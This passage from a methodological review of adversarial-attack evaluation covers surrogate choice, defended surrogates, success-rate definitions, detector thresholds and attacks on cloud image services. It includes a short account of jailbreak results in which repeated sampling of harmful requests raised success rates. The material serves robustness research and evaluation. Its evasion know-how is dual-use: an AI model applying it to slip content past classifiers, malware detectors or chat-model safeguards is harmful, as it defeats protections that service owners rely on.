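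All 27 versions came from one surrogate, which probably made them alike. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, gave the attacker more varied versions to choose from. They used 48 ImageNet models and 100 images, and for each image compared versions crafted on different models, leaving out models with the victim's architecture. For each version, they measured how far the image had to move in that version's direction to fool the attacker's other models, which required no queries to the victim. The attacker would then send the version that needed the least change on average.

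Their measure of success is the amount of change needed to fool the victim. A score of 1 means that the transferred attack needs as little change as a white-box attack on the victim, and 0 means that it needs as much as an attack that queries the victim 2,000 times. Negative scores are worse than that. For the best of three attacks, the results were:

| How the attacker chose the surrogate for each image | Score |
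|---|---|
| At random | −0.16 |
| By testing on the attacker's other models | 0.38 |
| The same, plus 200 queries to the victim | 0.40 |
| Best possible choice | 0.52 |

Choosing with the held-out models gave 79% of the possible improvement over a random choice for one attack, and 62% and 77% for the other two. Queries to the victim added very little. This is good independent evidence that an attacker can use other models to find a promising way to alter a given image. The score is not a success rate against a hidden victim, because it assumes the attacker knows exactly how far to go in the chosen direction, which takes a few queries to find out.

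The deepfake study shows how much an attacker could gain by always choosing the best version of each image from either attack. The upper bound on success was 64%, even after excluding surrogates that shared the victim's network design or had seen all of its manipulated training images. Average transfer was only 7% for one attack and 20% for the other, even with those surrogates included. The study did not test whether held-out detectors could identify the best versions without the victim's outputs.

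### From a ranking to a probability

An attacker can use a good ranking to choose which input to send first, but not to decide whether to send it. That decision requires comparing the probability of success with the threshold L / (G + L). A score can serve as that probability only if it is calibrated, so that about 90% of inputs with a score of about 0.9, for example, fool the victim. Levy and colleagues report how well their scores order the inputs, but not whether the scores are calibrated. Maho and colleagues do not produce probabilities.

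A rule learned on one task may not hold on another. When the crafting surrogate was a DenseNet and the victim a vision transformer, the top 5% succeeded 97% of the time on ImageNet, 78% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on road signs.

Counting successes on held-out surrogates gives a more cautious estimate. Suppose an input fools all n of them, and that they and the victim are independent draws from the same population of models. With 95% confidence, the chance of fooling another model from that population is at least

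0.05^(1/n).

| Held-out surrogates, all fooled | Lower bound on the chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 14 | 81% |
| 59 | 95% |

An attacker with a threshold of 0.8 would thus need 14 successes out of 14 to be reasonably sure about a single input. The bound applies only to an input chosen before the test. If the attacker tries thousands of inputs and sends those that fool all 14, some will have passed by luck.

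Three held-out surrogates can still be very informative when most inputs fool either nearly every model or almost none, as the CIFAR-10 figures suggest. To check this, the attacker can set aside one more surrogate as a mock victim and count how many top-ranked inputs fool it. Repeating the test with several mock victims would show whether the scores are calibrated for the kinds of model the attacker has, and how much the success rate varies from one model to another.

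The real victim may still be a different kind of model from the mock victims. In Katzir and Elovici's MNIST experiments, an attacker using neural networks as mock victims would have expected an 8% success rate without selecting inputs. The actual rate on random forests was 74%, so the attacker would have discarded a batch of inputs that mostly worked.

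## When do surrogate experiments understate the threat?

An evaluator who crafts attacks on a poor surrogate tests only weak attacks and may wrongly conclude that the victim is safe. This problem differs from discarding inputs that would have worked, because few of these inputs would succeed even if the attacker sent them all. Inputs crafted on another surrogate would do much better. High success on the surrogate doesn't rule out this problem, since an attack can fool its own surrogate nearly every time and hardly affect the victim.

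A surrogate experiment can understate the threat when the surrogate leaves out the victim's defence. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) discusses defences that transform each image before classifying it. Evaluators commonly crafted inputs on the original model, without the transformation, and tested them on the defended one. The defended model can pass this test only because its weaknesses differ from the original model's.

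Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, show how much a surrogate experiment can understate the threat. They placed each of eight purifiers, which try to remove an attacker's changes from an image, in front of the same ImageNet classifier. Inputs crafted on a surrogate without a purifier fooled the protected classifier 5 to 33% of the time, depending on the purifier. When the surrogate included a ninth purifier and the attack averaged over that purifier's random behaviour, success rose to between 58 and 96%. These victims were only partly hidden, because the surrogate contained their exact classifier.

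### Matching the victim's defence

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested the effect of the surrogate's defence on a larger scale, using 181 image classifiers, 18 as surrogates and the rest as victims. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection of models built to resist attacks. The nine attacks ranged from AutoAttack, a standard white-box test, to methods designed to transfer by stabilising the gradient or transforming the image. They could change each pixel by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

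The table gives the victims' error rate, averaged over all nine attacks. The defended surrogate is the one with median robustness in a white-box test:

| Victims | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6% | 77% | 27% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12% | 15% | 21% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24% | 57% | 32% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28% | 30% | 33% |

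On average, the attacks did more damage when the surrogate and victim both had a defence or both lacked one than when only one had a defence. An evaluator who tested a defended CIFAR-10 model only with undefended surrogates would find that the attacks added less than 3 percentage points to its error rate.

The difference is larger for an attacker who uses only the strongest attack. The best attack raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.61 points with undefended surrogates and by 17.19 points with a defended surrogate, which is 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, the ratio was 2.15. The CIFAR-10 result averages over 66 victims and 10,000 images, so luck in choosing the best attack can explain little of it.

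Both multiples compare only the damage above the error rate without an attack. The total error rate rose from 16.9% to 29.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.0% to 36.2% on ImageNet. The defended models still labelled most images correctly, but tests with undefended surrogates missed more than half of the damage.

An evaluator may not need to guess the victim's exact defence. Fenaux and colleagues tried ten additional defended CIFAR-10 surrogates, from the least to the most robust, and found no consistent relationship between a surrogate's robustness and the success of attacks built on it against other defended models. The correlations lay between −0.5 and 0.5 depending on the attack, which is inconclusive with only ten surrogates.

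### A game between attacker and defender

Fenaux and colleagues also asked whether a defender should reveal that a model has a defence. They treated the choice as a game in which the defender deploys a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker chooses an attack and a type of surrogate. The attacker wants the victim's error rate to be as high as possible, and the defender wants it to be as low as possible. On ImageNet, the choices that matter are:

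| Attacker's choice | Undefended victim | Defended victim |
|---|---|---|
| OPS attack, undefended surrogate | 68.0% | 32.0% |
| VNI-FGSM attack, defended surrogate | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the attacker can use only undefended surrogates, the defender should always deploy the defended model, and the error rate is 32.0%. If defended surrogates are also available and the two sides choose at the same time, each does best by varying its choice. The defender deploys the undefended model 12% of the time, the attacker uses the undefended surrogate 4% of the time, and the expected error rate is 36.2%. The 2.15 figure is the ratio of the second error rate to the first, after subtracting from each the 28.3% of images that the defended models mislabel without an attack.

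If the defender commits to the defended model and announces it, the attacker always uses a defended surrogate and the error rate rises to 36.4%. Secrecy therefore lowers the error rate by only about 0.2 points. On CIFAR-10 it makes no difference, because both sides should always choose the defended model. When Fenaux and colleagues analysed each attack separately on both datasets, an announcement raised the error rate by at most 1.04 points. Allowing defended surrogates raises it much more, by 4.22 points on ImageNet and 12.58 on CIFAR-10.

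Even the small benefit of secrecy on ImageNet depends on counting the mistakes the models make without an attack. Defended models make more of these, so an undefended model is sometimes the better choice. If only the errors added by the attack counted, the defended model would be better against both of the attacker's options, and secrecy would have no value.

### Do defended surrogates also work on ordinary victims?

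*RobustBlack* had found a similar pattern on ImageNet in 2024, also with a budget of 4/255. For most attacks, it compared defended and undefended surrogates of the same architecture, so architecture cannot explain the difference. Against an undefended victim, defended surrogates lowered the success rate by an average of 35.19 points. Against defended victims, they raised it by an average of 6.42 points. (Both averages include two attacks that also query the victim.)

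In one case, the GHOST attack, which varies the connections inside the surrogate, fooled a defended transformer 0.53% of the time with an undefended surrogate and 8.16% of the time, about 15 times as often, with a defended one. A white-box attack, which has full access to the target, fooled the same transformer about 26% of the time, more than three times as often as GHOST did with the defended surrogate.

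Awad and colleagues found the same advantage against defended victims. For each of 36 architectures, they took a pretrained standard model and used adversarial training to produce a defended version. They then tested attacked images from eight of the smaller models on sixteen larger ones. Defended victims labelled 13% of these images correctly when the surrogate was also defended, and 48% when it was not.

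The studies disagree about ordinary victims. Awad and colleagues found that defended surrogates were slightly better against these as well, whereas *RobustBlack* found them much worse. The perturbation budget is a likely reason. The table shows how often attacks fooled undefended victims:

| Experiment | Budget | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RobustBlack*, ImageNet, GHOST attack | 4/255 | 49% | 18% |
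| Jiang and Chen, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 84% | 29% |
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | 67% | 73% |
| Jiang and Chen, ImageNet | 16/255 | 44% | 76% |
| Wang and colleagues, ImageNet, two victims | 16/255 | 6% | 70% |

Defended surrogates were worse in the experiments with small budgets and better in those with a budget of 16/255. The dataset alone cannot explain this, because both groups include experiments on ImageNet. The comparison by Wang and colleagues is less clean than the others because their two surrogates also had different architectures, but they attacked the same ordinary ResNet-50 with both budgets. Inputs crafted on a defended transformer fooled this target 79% of the time at 16/255, while inputs crafted on a defended ResNet-50 fooled it only 5.6% of the time at 4/255, even though that surrogate had the same architecture as the target.

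Maho and colleagues suggest that a larger change to the image might help because fooling a robust model takes a large change, and a change that large will also fool weaker models. A small budget rules out such changes.

How strongly the surrogate is defended may matter too. Awad and colleagues trained theirs to resist changes of only 2/255, whereas *RobustBlack* concentrated on highly robust models. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) found that slightly robust models were the best surrogates for targeted attacks on other architectures, although more robust ones did better against defended victims. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) attributes the advantage of mild adversarial training to a trade-off between the surrogate's smoothness and how closely its gradients match the victim's.

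An evaluator should therefore try both kinds of surrogate, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommended. Relying only on a copy of the victim's architecture and training procedure is unsafe. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that such a copy, which researchers had assumed to be the worst case, gave "highly misleading estimates" of robustness, and that surrogates taken from an earlier stage of training produced stronger attacks.

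Attack settings may also need to change with the surrogate. Many newer attacks use input diversity by default, but in Jiang and Chen's ImageNet experiment it weakened attacks crafted on the defended surrogate. An evaluator who switches to a defended surrogate and keeps this default would still underestimate the threat.

### Picking a surrogate at random

Two surrogates with the same kind of defence can still give very different results. In experiments by Maho and colleagues, a white-box attack fooled one victim on half the images with an average change of 0.19 brightness steps per pixel, while an attack using 2,000 queries needed an average change of 9.7. A transfer attacker who picked one of 45 other models at random as a surrogate had almost a 50% chance of doing worse than the query attack. One model was a poor surrogate for every victim, while another worked well against all of them.

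A few queries can help the attacker choose a surrogate. Maho and colleagues sent 200 unaltered images to the victim and looked for the surrogate whose answers were most similar to the victim's. On their scale from 0 (the query attack) to 1 (the white-box attack), this method scored 0.18 on average. That is better than a random choice, but testing altered images on the attacker's other models scored much higher, at 0.38, and takes no queries. Hiding the victim therefore did little to stop the attacker from finding a good surrogate. An evaluator who picks a surrogate at random will underestimate an attacker who has a collection of models and tests on them first.

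Crafting each input on several surrogates at once reduces the risk of relying on a bad one. The average score was 0.43 with three random surrogates and 0.62 with three chosen by testing on other models. Using more surrogates does not necessarily make up for poor selection. Against one victim, 20 random surrogates scored 0.47, while three selected with the help of queries scored 0.56.

The best surrogate also depends on the attack. In the deepfake experiments of *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, sharing the victim's network design raised AutoAttack's success by 22 points, but sharing its training data raised it by only 3. For the other attack, sharing the design added 13 points and sharing the training data added 19. An evaluator who finds the best surrogate for one attack and reuses it for another may again understate the threat.

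### Average and best-case attackers

An evaluator with results from many surrogates can report the average success rate, the success rate of the best single surrogate, or the per-input rate, which is the share of inputs for which the version from at least one surrogate fools the victim. The average can never exceed the best single rate, which can never exceed the per-input rate. Suppose the attacks made with each of four surrogates succeed on a different quarter of the inputs. The average and the best single rate are both 25%, but the per-input rate is 100%.

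These figures differed widely in the deepfake study. Its two attacks averaged only 7% and 20% success, but when an image counted as a success if any version from either attack worked, the average rose to 96%, with at least 63% for every victim. An attacker could reach these rates by sending all 118 versions of each image.

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) assumed that the attacker had 24 public models and 11 attacks and would choose the best of the 264 model-attack pairs. Under this attack, undefended victims labelled no images correctly on any of three datasets, and the accuracy of the best adversarially trained ImageNet model fell from 63% to 36%. An evaluator can find the best pair only by looking at the victim's answers, so an attacker facing a hidden victim might not choose it.

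Each way of choosing or combining surrogates answers a different question:

| Surrogate | What the result estimates | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One picked at random | The average, with a large margin of error | How might one uninformed attacker do? |
| Average over a collection | Expected success of a blind choice from that collection | How do uninformed attackers do on average? |
| Chosen by testing on other models | Success of a capable attacker without access to the victim | How exposed is a hidden victim? |
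| Best single surrogate | Success of an attacker who knows which surrogate to use | How bad could one well-chosen attack be? |
| Best version of each input | An upper limit for the surrogates and attacks tested | Could any of the crafted versions work? |

An evaluator can lower the average simply by adding poor surrogates, so a low average is weak evidence that a victim is safe. A high average is strong evidence of danger, because even an attacker who chose blindly would often succeed. A high per-input rate is weaker evidence of danger, because an attacker who can send only one version may be unable to match it. A low per-input rate is stronger evidence of safety, because the victim resisted nearly everything in the test, although it could still be vulnerable to an attack crafted on a surrogate that the evaluator did not try.

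## Which measurement choices change the reported rate?

Suppose an evaluator crafts 200 altered inputs on a surrogate and runs them through a victim model. The victim mislabels 20 of the original inputs and 50 of the altered ones. Of those 50 errors, 32 are new and 18 were already present before the attack. The attack corrects the other two original errors by chance. On the surrogate, 160 of the altered inputs succeed. The victim mislabels 45 of those 160, and 29 of the 45 are new errors.

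The evaluator could report any of these figures as the attack's success rate:

| Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| 50/200 = 25% | How often is the victim wrong on altered inputs, whatever the cause? |
| 32/180 = 17.8% | How often does the attack break an input that the victim handled correctly? |
| 45/160 = 28.1% | When an input has fooled the surrogate, how often is the victim wrong too? |
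| 29/200 = 14.5% | How many of all attempts pass the surrogate test and cause a new error? |

The perceived success rate is 80% in every case. The 25% potential rate and the 28.1% transfer rate both count errors that existed before the attack as successes. The 14.5% actual rate excludes those errors. Including them would raise it to 45/200, or 22.5%.

Some papers, including *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), count changed labels instead of wrong ones. In the example, this would count the 32 new errors, the two corrections, and any old errors where the victim switched from one wrong label to another, so the rate could be anywhere from 17% to 26%.

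### Errors the victim already made

A rate that includes old errors credits the attack with the victim's ordinary mistakes. The bias is upward and is largest for inaccurate victims, so it can even reverse a comparison between two models. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* reports unfiltered error rates for attacks crafted on a ResNet-50. Three of its attacks, from the most basic to the strongest, gave these results:

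| Attack | Undefended vision transformer | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| VMI-FGSM | 31.9% | 41.9% |

The defended model's error rate hardly changes as the attack gets stronger, which suggests that most of its errors are unrelated to the attack, even though these figures make it look easier to fool than the undefended model.

If images are filtered only by whether the surrogates label them correctly, a victim's ordinary errors can still count as attack successes. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used 5,000 ImageNet images that all seven of its surrogates labelled correctly. Its 18 victims included those seven, but the other 11 may have mislabelled some images before any attack. One victim was a spiking neural network, whose units pass on discrete pulses. PGD fooled it 54%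 of the time from a ResNet-50 surrogate and 57% of the time from a vision transformer, although the inputs from the transformer fooled four ordinary convolutional networks only 8 to 17% of the time. The spiking network's rate could be similar for both surrogates because it already mislabelled many of the images, or because any noise can upset it.

Even when a paper states how it selected images, its attack success rate may include images that were misclassified before the attack. Wang and colleagues say they kept only images that every system they compared labelled correctly. But in their purifier tests, accuracy on unaltered images was 100% without a purifier and between 87% and 98% with one, so they seem to have checked only the classifier without a purifier. Ordinary PGD succeeded 5.0% of the time against a purifier called ContrastDiff, but the error rate was already 4.6% without any attack.

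To keep the victim's existing errors out of the attack success rate, an evaluator can count errors only on inputs that the victim labelled correctly before the attack, and report its original error rate separately. Comparing several victims requires one set of inputs that all of them label correctly. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used 5,000 such images for its ten main models.

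A shared set makes the comparison fair but probably biases the rates downward, because images that every model gets right tend to be less ambiguous. Even after filtering, the choice of images can change the rate substantially. When Ozbulak and colleagues attacked filtered images, PGD's average transfer rate between one pair of models was 53% on the tenth of the images that were hardest to attack and 86% on the most fragile tenth. For a second attack, the averages were 12% and 57%.

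The unfiltered rate is still useful to a defender who wants to know how many malicious files will get through, because a file that the detector misses without an attack does just as much harm as one that needed an attack to get past it.

### The attacker's goal and the size of the change

Many transfer experiments on images use an untargeted goal and a perturbation budget of 16/255 per pixel. Wang and colleagues argue that this common protocol overstates transfer. They crafted inputs with seven attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on three ordinary networks with other architectures, first under the common protocol and then under stricter ones. The table shows average success on the victims for three of the attacks, and success on the surrogate for the strongest:

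| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |
| OPS, on the surrogate | 99.8% | 96.4% | 100.0% | 95.0% |

The perceived success rate for OPS barely changes between protocols, but the drop from surrogate to victim is 28 percentage points under the common protocol, 82 with the smaller budget, 88 with a targeted goal and 95 with both. How misleading the surrogate appears therefore depends largely on the protocol. Wang and colleagues prefer the untargeted test at 4/255 and regard combining the smaller budget with a targeted goal as too strict for a main result.

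They reason that a large change to an image can damage content that every model relies on. Many models will then make mistakes even if they share no particular weakness, and an untargeted test counts every mistake as a success. Such damage seldom produces the label the attacker chose, so a targeted test mostly excludes these mistakes. Results under the common protocol also depend heavily on the surrogate. With the defended transformer described earlier as the surrogate, PGD averaged 78.5%.

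PGD inputs crafted on the ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded only 6.2% of the time, however, which is some evidence against their explanation. Those inputs had the same budget as the ones that succeeded more than 70% of the time, so a change of that size does not by itself make the victim models misclassify. An evaluator could measure the general damage by adding random noise, or changes crafted for other images, within the same budget and counting the errors.

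The criticism that results are overstated also concerns how much the models have in common, not how often the attack works. If a real attacker can alter images by 16/255, the successes are real regardless of their cause.

The targeted figures may be too low because Wang and colleagues ran the attacks on these classifiers for only ten steps. Some attacks failed even on the surrogate. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, an attack called AWT produced the chosen label on the surrogate only 14% of the time. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* allows 300 steps for targeted attacks. With the same perturbation budget and a ResNet-50 surrogate, an attack called L2T reached 84% against a Swin transformer and 42% against another vision transformer. L2T was not among the seven attacks, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the extra steps. Running an attack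 for longer can still matter greatly, as when Suya and colleagues raised one targeted attack's success from below 20% to nearly 80%.

A generous budget can also hide differences between defences. In the purifier experiment described earlier, the untargeted attack from the surrogate with a purifier had these success rates against the eight victims:

| Budget | Weakest result | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|
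| 4/255 | 58% | 96% |
| 8/255 | 97% | 100% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 100% |

At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the results did not show which purifier was best. The same tests show that targeted attacks can still transfer, since their success rates at that budget were between 62% and 97%, although the surrogate shared the victim's classifier.

The perturbation budget can also change the ranking of attacks. When attacks were transferred between adversarially trained classifiers, PGD and OPS had nearly the same average success rate at 4/255 (5.8% and 5.9%). At 16/255, PGD averaged 37.2% and OPS 48.5%.

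A larger budget and an untargeted goal both raise the victim's rate. Evaluators should therefore report results for several budgets and for both targeted and untargeted goals, and say which combination matches what a real attacker could do. Suya and colleagues also recommend including targeted attacks, small budgets and adversarially trained victims. In their untargeted tests on ordinary models, almost every attack had a success rate close to 100% at the usual budget, which made the attacks hard to compare, but success could fall below 60% at a budget of 8/255.

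### What the surrogate and victim have in common

Li and colleagues state that their simulated attacker knows nothing about the victim except its training data. Many other experiments make the same assumption without stating it. Any evaluator who downloads two ImageNet models and uses one to attack the other has given the attacker a surrogate trained on the victim's data.

Suya and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker's data has no overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap with the victim's. They compare the distributions the data came from, not the individual examples, so two separate samples from one collection still count as complete overlap. Several of the experiments described earlier split a dataset in half, which counts as complete overlap even though the attacker and victim share no examples.

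Most of the transfer attacks in their review assume complete overlap between the surrogate's and the victim's training data. They found none designed for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the victim's, which they consider perhaps the most relevant case in practice. Shared data probably biases the success rate upward, but existing experiments do not establish by how much. An evaluator can estimate this bias by also training a surrogate on independently collected and labelled data and reporting both surrogates' results.

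Choosing only victims that resemble the surrogate has a similar effect. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, the LinBP attack, crafted on a ResNet-50, had a transfer rate of 93% to another convolutional network and 10% to a vision transformer. Testing only convolutional victims would have left out the second result.

Evaluators can also make the attack easier by skipping steps that a deployed victim performs. Image classifiers usually resize and crop their inputs, but many experiments feed the altered image straight into the network. When Li and colleagues restored each victim's normal preparation steps, average accuracy under a basic attack rose from 86.2% to 87.8%. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* warns against another shortcut, testing images in floating-point form. A real attacker normally has to save the image as a file, which rounds its pixel values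 and may undo part of a small change. Evaluators should save the altered images in a standard format, reload them and pass them through the victim's full pipeline.

### Settings tuned on the victim

If an evaluator tries many settings and reports the one that worked best on the victim, the reported rate is too high for two reasons. The best score is partly luck, as the earlier calculation of selection bias showed, and choosing that setting uses information about the victim that an attacker could not have had.

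Li and colleagues tuned each attack's settings on 500 images that they left out of the final test, so the results don't benefit from settings that happened to suit the test images. However, they used their ten main models for both tuning and testing, so the tuning still used information about those victims. They therefore repeated the test on 15 other victims that they had not used for tuning. Their conclusions stayed largely the same, except that a different combination of attack and surrogate performed best. The results on these 15 models are the better estimate of success against a hidden victim.

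The number of attack steps also affects the reported rate, though it is easy to overlook. Suya and colleagues tracked success on the victim as an attack progressed and found that, against one adversarially trained victim, it peaked after about ten steps. The surrogate's loss kept rising, so the attacker could not tell from it when to stop. An evaluator who reports the peak therefore overstates what the attacker would achieve.

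Stopping too early has the opposite effect. In other tests, success on the surrogates reached 100% almost at once, while success on the victim was still low and climbing. Suya and colleagues therefore advise against using surrogate success or loss to decide when to stop, and leave the search for a better signal to future work. In the meantime, an evaluator can use mock victims to choose the number of steps, then fix that number before testing the real victim.

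### Best of several tries

Suppose that each try has an independent chance p of success. The chance that at least one of K tries succeeds is then

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%. The number 392 comes from a published comparison of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chat model comply with a harmful request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise that comparison in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. One method had a reported success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first had generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising for judgment, while the other had generated only one.

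Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much repetition alone could raise the success rate by sending 160 unmodified requests to one chat model 50 times each, with its output set to be highly random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. Most of the jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored below 60% on the same model, although that study used a different judge.

The formula assumes independent tries, so it applies to evasion attacks only with care. An ordinary classifier gives the same image the same label every time, so resending an image doesn't help unless the victim includes a random step, as some purifiers do. An attacker can instead send different versions of an image, but their results are not independent. If versions succeed 5% of the time on average, 50 independent tries would give a rate of 92%, but the rate stays at 5% if the same 5% of images always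 work and the rest never do. The evaluator therefore has to measure the best-of-K rate directly.

The best-of-K rate applies only to an attacker who can send all K versions. An attacker who can send only one has to choose it before seeing how the victim responds. In the jailbreak experiments, choosing with a separate scoring model gave only slightly lower success than choosing with the judge, but the researchers had trained that scoring model in the same way as the judge. A held-out surrogate may agree with a hidden victim much less closely.

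Yu and colleagues proposed a test that counts an input as successful only if it fools all 18 victims, and no input did. This is a fair test of universal transfer, but it greatly understates the threat to any one victim.

Reporting the best of several tries as if it were a single try biases the rate upward. Evaluators should give the single-try rate first, then the best-of-K rate, along with the number of tries K and how the best one was selected. They should compare two attacks only at the same K.

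### Comparisons between unequal attackers

The reported success rate may depend more on which of the victim model's outputs the attacker can see than on the choice of attack. The term "black-box" covers both attacks that use only the victim's predicted label and attacks that use all its confidence scores. Suya and colleagues compared targeted attacks limited to 10,000 queries. The best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that used all the confidence scores succeeded almost every time.

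Suya and colleagues found that researchers often compare a new attack with older ones designed for attackers who know less. Their main example is ODS-RGF, a query attack that uses four surrogates to choose promising changes. Its published comparison was with the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues added the same four surrogates to the Square Attack in the simplest way they could. They crafted inputs on the surrogates, sent them to the victim, and ran the Square Attack only on the images for which this failed.

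| Attack | Surrogates | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a transfer attempt | Four | 100% | 117 |

The simple combination needed less than a tenth of the queries that ODS-RGF did, which overturned the claim that ODS-RGF was the best method available. If the images that failed to transfer at first needed the usual 2,317 queries, then an average of 117 queries means that about 95% transferred on the first attempt.

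Unequal computation can distort a comparison in the same way. Three attacks that Li and colleagues tested calculate many gradients per step on randomly altered copies of the image and average them. Simple baselines given the same number of gradient calculations did better than all three, so the averaging probably explained most of the attacks' advantage. Another attack, NAA, lowered the victims' average accuracy from 92% to 73% when added to a basic method, but made no difference when added to a stronger method that had already lowered accuracy to 42%.

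Equal numbers of steps do not guarantee equal effort either, because some attacks take longer per step. Suya and colleagues compared two attacks, one nearly twice as fast as the other. The faster one did slightly worse after the same number of steps but better after the same running time. They recommend comparing attacks at equal running time, since an attacker cares about both the result and the effort it takes.

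A weak baseline makes a new attack look like a bigger advance than it is. To avoid this, evaluators should give every attack the same queries, feedback, data, surrogates and time, and state what these were.

### The alarm threshold

A detector's owner can change the score at which it raises an alarm without retraining the model, and the attack's success rate changes too. In this invented example, a malware detector scores 1,000 benign files and 100 malicious ones:

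| Alarm when the score is above | False alarms on benign files | Malicious files missed before the attack | Malicious files missed after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 15 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 1 | 12 |

The model and the altered files are the same in every row, but the potential success rate is 60%, 35% or 12% depending on the threshold. The experiment overstates the threat if the evaluator's threshold is higher than the deployed detector's, and understates it if the threshold is lower. The deployed detector may not use the default of 0.5, since an owner who can tolerate only one false alarm per 1,000 files would have to use 0.9.

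The threshold also affects comparisons between detectors. A detector that raises five times as many false alarms as another may resist an attack better only because it flags more files of every kind. Before the attack begins, the evaluator should choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and fix each detector's threshold to match it, using benign files kept out of the test. Reporting attack success at several false-alarm rates lets owners with different tolerances find the figure that applies to them.

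The attacker also chooses how far below the surrogate's alarm threshold a file must score to count as a success. A stricter cutoff lowers the perceived success rate, but the files that still count will usually be more likely to evade the victim. Two evaluators could run the same attack on the same models and report different transfer rates because they set this cutoff differently, so they need to state it too.

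## What changes when the victim is a real online service?

A photo sent to an online image service goes through several steps. The sender's software usually compresses it into a JPEG file. The service decodes the file, shrinks or crops the image to the size its model accepts, and runs the model. It may also run filters that look for manipulated or banned images. It then turns the model's output into a reply, such as a list of the five most likely labels or a paragraph of text. An altered image has to keep its effect through all of these steps, so a test on a local copy of the model alone omits most of the steps where an attack can fail.

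### Shortcuts in local tests

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, examined attacks that query the victim, for which researchers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. Their paper, which they presented at an ICLR workshop in 2025, describes shortcuts in the local tests of several widely used attacks:

- Encoding: the tests added the changes directly to the array of numbers that the network reads. Services such as Google Cloud Vision accept JPEG files, and JPEG compression discards fine detail, which can include part of the attack.
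- Resizing: the tests shrank each photo to the model's input size and then attacked the small version. An outsider does not know that size and has to alter the original photo, which usually has many more pixels.
- Invalid pixels: brightness values run from 0 to 255, and cloud services reject anything outside that range. Local code accepts such values without an error. One attack, called Bandits, did not remove them, so some of its successes may have been images that nobody could upload.

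Wu and colleagues attribute these shortcuts partly to convenience and cost. Attacking 1,000 images with 1,000 queries each takes a million queries, which would cost about $1,000 on a typical commercial service. Sending them one at a time would take 6 to 23 days, at half a second to two seconds per answer. A local model that answers 100 queries per second would finish in under three hours.

They then ran three attacks on 1,000 images, one from each ImageNet class, against local models and cloud services. Each attack could change any pixel by up to 5% of the brightness range and use up to 1,000 queries. SimBA, which tries random changes one at a time, succeeded only about 5% of the time in both settings. The Square Attack, which tries square patches at random positions, succeeded less often against the cloud services and needed more queries. Bandits, which uses queries to estimate the victim's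 gradient, also did much worse against them.

Resizing probably explains much of the drop for Bandits. A service that shrinks a photo by bilinear interpolation calculates each new pixel from a few of the old ones, and some old pixels may not be used at all. For example, plain bilinear interpolation from 896 × 896 pixels to 224 × 224 uses only 4 of every 16 pixels. Changing the other 12 doesn't affect the service's answer, so an attacker who estimates gradients from the answers gets a gradient of zero for those pixels.

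Wu and colleagues do not name the cloud services they attacked. They built one such service, DeepAPI, for this kind of test, and it runs public classifiers that researchers often attack locally. If all the results come from DeepAPI, the pipeline can account for the whole drop in attack success. If some come from commercial services, part of the drop may be due to attacking a different model.

Compression, resizing and limits on pixel values affect an altered image however the attacker made it, so they also matter to an attacker who sends no queries. The cost of queries and the difficulty of estimating gradients through a resizing step don't affect this attacker, who calculates gradients on a surrogate. But this attacker can't correct for the victim's processing, whereas an attacker with queries can, because every answer reflects the whole pipeline. If the surrogate lacks the victim's compression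 step, compression lowers the actual success rate but not the perceived rate.

### Compression, detection and human inspection

In *How stealthy is stealthy?* (June 2025), Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues measured three obstacles separately. They used four query attacks, including their own, ECLIPSE, to make a ResNet152V2 classifier label cats as dogs. They compressed the altered images as JPEGs, trained a detector to tell altered images from originals, and asked 127 people to rate how altered various images looked.

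| Attack | Kept its effect after JPEG compression | Detector's AUC | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 0.96 | 9% |
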